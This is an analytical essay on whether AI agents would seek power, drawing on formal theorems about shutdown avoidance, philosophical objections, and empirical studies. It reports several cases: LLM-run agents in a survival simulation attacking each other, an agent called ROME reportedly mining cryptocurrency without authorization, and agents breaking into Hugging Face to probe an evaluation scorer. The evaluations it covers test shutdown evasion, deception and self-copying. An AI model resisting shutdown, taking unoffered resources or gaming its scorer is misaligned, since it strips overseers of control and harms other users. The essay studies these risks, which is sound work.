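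Alexander Turner and colleagues used this kind of symmetry to prove that, in environments like this one, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the bound to three-quarters for an environment with four such end states. They suggest that in the video game *Pac-Man*, where a living player can reach far more end states than a dead one, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

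This argument holds only if the robot gives weight to rewards in the distant future. If γ is zero, only the reward of its next state counts, and the corridor is no more likely than the "off" state to have the higher reward.

Turner and colleagues' proofs are about agents staying switched on and keeping their options open. They only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. In one of their examples, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

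The theorem is also weak evidence about trained AI systems. It assumes optimal behavior in a finite world, while even very good trained systems rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their surroundings. Developers also don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained system's goals may differ from what they rewarded.

### An agent that counts sheep

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains many harmless states, in which the agent does things like count sheep. Suppose there are nine sheep-counting states, in any of which the agent can stay, and three ordinary rooms. By the same counting argument, nine of the 12 end states are in Dreamland, so the agent would go there three times in four.

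If this prediction is right, engineers can remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. If it's wrong, it's presumably because a sensible agent would see that counting one flock is much like counting another and value all nine states about equally. In that case, the number of end states on each path doesn't predict what an agent will do.

The objection succeeds against arguments that rely only on counting, since anyone can change the count by dividing the world up differently. It is weaker against the claim that resources are useful. An agent with a planet's worth of matter can produce results that differ by almost any standard, whereas few goals depend on which sheep the agent counts.

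Another objection is that the theorem ignores how agents come to have their values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most rearrangements of his values favor some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, the chance that an AI system would want to avoid shutdown depends on its training.

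He also argues that proving an agent would avoid shutdown doesn't prove it would try to disempower humanity. An agent with that goal would resist being switched off, but so might one that only wanted to finish saving the whales.

### When a random agent would choose power

In his paper *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased toward some kinds of choice, including those that leave more options open later, but not guaranteed to make them. According to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that this would lead agents to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options. Gallow adds that wanting to keep options open is different from wanting to make them as secure as possible. The archive agent expands for security, so a bias toward options would not fully explain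 its behavior.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. His agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. He assumes only that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to the various outcomes.

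Suppose one position lets the agent bring about outcome A or B, and another lets it bring about A, B or C. If C is the outcome it likes best, it takes the second position. Otherwise the two are equally good and it picks at random. Since C is best one time in three, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability

$$\frac13+\frac23\times\frac12=\frac23.$$

Tarsney proves that the probability is always above one half when one position offers everything another does and more. It rises to 1 when the better position lets the agent do better whatever it wants. In that case, the agent would even take a small risk to reach the better position.

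Money, energy and computing power come close to being useful for any goal, which gives some support to the claim that agents would seek resources. Tarsney calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than for survival, because it takes some idealization to suppose that a resource helps with every goal. Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others.

In those cases, we may not be able to say which option a random agent would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent could have either the power to veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or the power to promote one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows what each power is worth to two different agents.

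| | Three outcomes are perfect and one is worthless | One outcome is perfect and three are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Power to veto one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Power to promote one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the power to veto. The archive agent is like this, since any future with an intact archive will do. The agent that is hard to please prefers the power to promote, and an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is more like this one. Without knowing an agent's goals, we couldn't tell which power it would seek.

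The prediction is much more precise if the agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would rank any other position higher. Tarsney concludes that an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power will be tempted by it unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require it to give up a great deal. In a world with many strong rivals, the usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to what an agent will do.

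He doesn't work out how many random agents would take the gamble, but a simple case gives a rough idea. An agent values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and its present situation at v. It can keep its present situation or try for absolute power, which gives it the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. It gambles when p is greater than v. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fraction p of such agents will gamble. One in ten would try with a 10 percent chance of success, and nearly all would try with a 99 percent chance.

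Seeking power doesn't always take power from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that anyone's suggestion will win, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power usually limits another's, and two agents can't use the same ton of iron.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Thorstad is right that none of these results establishes that agents would pursue resources to a catastrophic degree. Turner's theorem covers perfect agents with shuffled rewards, and Tarsney's covers agents whose goals are almost entirely unknown. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

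The best reply to Thorstad is that people could be in danger even if catastrophic pursuit, as he states it, is false. He asks whether *many* agents would *probably* go that far, but a single agent that did so and succeeded would be enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Much lower chances might be enough too. Suppose that only one highly capable agent in a hundred would sacrifice humanity for resources, and that companies deploy a hundred such agents with independently acquired goals. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

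$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%.$$

This reply doesn't show that the true figure is as high as one in a hundred. The other 99 agents might also stop the dangerous one, and if all hundred are copies of one system, their goals aren't independent. Thorstad would add that governments and donors now give the danger so much attention that the argument for it needs to be just as strong. The disagreement is therefore partly about who has the burden of proof. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system that could defeat everyone might reasonably ask for evidence that it is safe, even if no philosopher has shown that it is probably dangerous.

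### What language models write about instrumental goals

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories, which test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks computer systems, runs copies of itself, hides unwanted behavior, deceives people, or appears to share people's goals for strategic reasons. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behavior being tested.

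Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, at 16 points in its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers. In the last stage, automatic checkers rewarded it for correct solutions in fields such as mathematics and programming.

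| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental behavior, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The peak at step 200 may be partly noise. The rate was 34.2 percent at step 175 and 38.2 percent at step 275, and the two judges that Alparslan and colleagues used agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak. The later fall seems less likely to be noise. Compared with the model that had learned only from examples, the final model stopped showing the behavior on 13 tasks and started showing it on three. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The paper reports two sets of significance levels for this comparison,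 but all are below 5 percent. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always bring more instrumental behavior. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for work that passes a mathematics or code checker does little to encourage it to gather resources or protect itself. Rewarding a model for running a business over several months might have a different effect.

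The test measures what a model writes, and some of its prompts encourage bad behavior. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks it to include steps that people might not notice immediately. None of the six categories is directly about gathering resources, although running extra copies of a model would take some computing power. Even a model that scored 100 percent might have no plans outside the test.

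### Hungry agents on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in charge of agents that need scarce resources to survive. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. Staying still uses one unit of energy, moving uses two, and each food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions include these rules but don't tell the agent to survive.

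In the harshest version, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that kills the other can gain at most about 20 more steps of standing still. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and their spreads fit six trials per condition, so the table lists the results as counts out of six.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
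|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column is for the version without the game sentence. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini neither attacked nor shared in that version.)

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the instructions included an extra sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that its aggression reflects a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. With so few trials, however, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The drop could also mean that GPT-4o continues whatever kind of story the instructions suggest. In addition, a goal that one sentence can remove is not much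 like the archive agent's goal.

In another test, agents were told to fetch a treasure from the north. When the path was safe, nearly every model complied in all trials. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33 percent for four of the eight models, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time. Those three got only about half as far north as they usually did on the safe path, which suggests that they died on the way. A model that turned back may have valued survival in itself, or it may have concluded that it had to survive to collect the treasure.

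The paper's results are a poor fit for its conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked, and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro under the default instructions.

A less dramatic result is more relevant to unlimited expansion. In a larger simulation with plenty of food and a cap on the population, agents run by GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while agents run by GPT-4o kept exploring. This may mean that GPT-4.1-mini stops more readily than GPT-4o, but exploring isn't the same as hoarding, and the agents had no way to convert the landscape into something else.

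Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned these habits from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. They leave open whether the models form their own goals or only reproduce patterns. Either could be dangerous in an agent with real tools, but an agent that imitates a desperate person for 20 steps would not necessarily follow a plan for decades. All the models tested are also much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

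### Computing power and access outside games

An agent that took real resources nobody had offered it would be more worrying. ROME, an agent that Alibaba trained to write software and use computer tools, reportedly began mining cryptocurrency without authorization during training. Mining uses computing power to earn digital money, so if the report is correct, ROME diverted computing power that its developers wanted for something else.

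The agent's reason matters as much as the act, because money is an instrumental goal only for an agent that expects to use it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on ROME, describes training data that included records of commands people typed to administer computer systems, taken from developer forums. ROME might have copied a familiar sequence of commands with no further aim, or it might have found that extra activity was somehow associated with reward. Evidence that it saved the proceeds and later spent them on more computing power would point much more clearly to a plan.

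In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organization METR found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Knowing this is instrumentally useful to an agent that wants a high score, so the incident supports the claim that some current agents pursue instrumental goals at other people's expense, although these agents weren't seeking matter or energy.

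### From computing time to converted matter

An agent can gain resources by taking over more computing time, without converting any matter. An operator can stop the program and still have the processors. Converting matter would require mines, factories and power plants that ran without human help, and an agent able to direct them for years. An agent that can take over a server may be far from able to run a copper mine.

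A thousand processors that use a kilowatt each draw one megawatt, or about six trillionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent might want the first megawatt for a task and have no use for a second. Predicting that it would go on to cover the planet with solar collectors requires knowing whether its desire for energy has a limit and what else it values.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents a long task that needs a known amount of computing power, letting them acquire more even though this visibly harms other users, and seeing whether they stop when they have enough. They could vary how much the extra power improves the chance of success, from a large gain to one in a million, to find the smallest gain for which agents keep acquiring more. They could also check whether agents behave the same way when one sentence of the instructions changes.

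Good behavior in such a test would be only partly reassuring. If Tarsney is right, the temptation is greatest for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, and no current agent has been in that position. An agent that stops at one megawatt while its operators can switch it off might act differently once they can't. Researchers can't safely test this, so they would have to infer its behavior from what they know about its goals.
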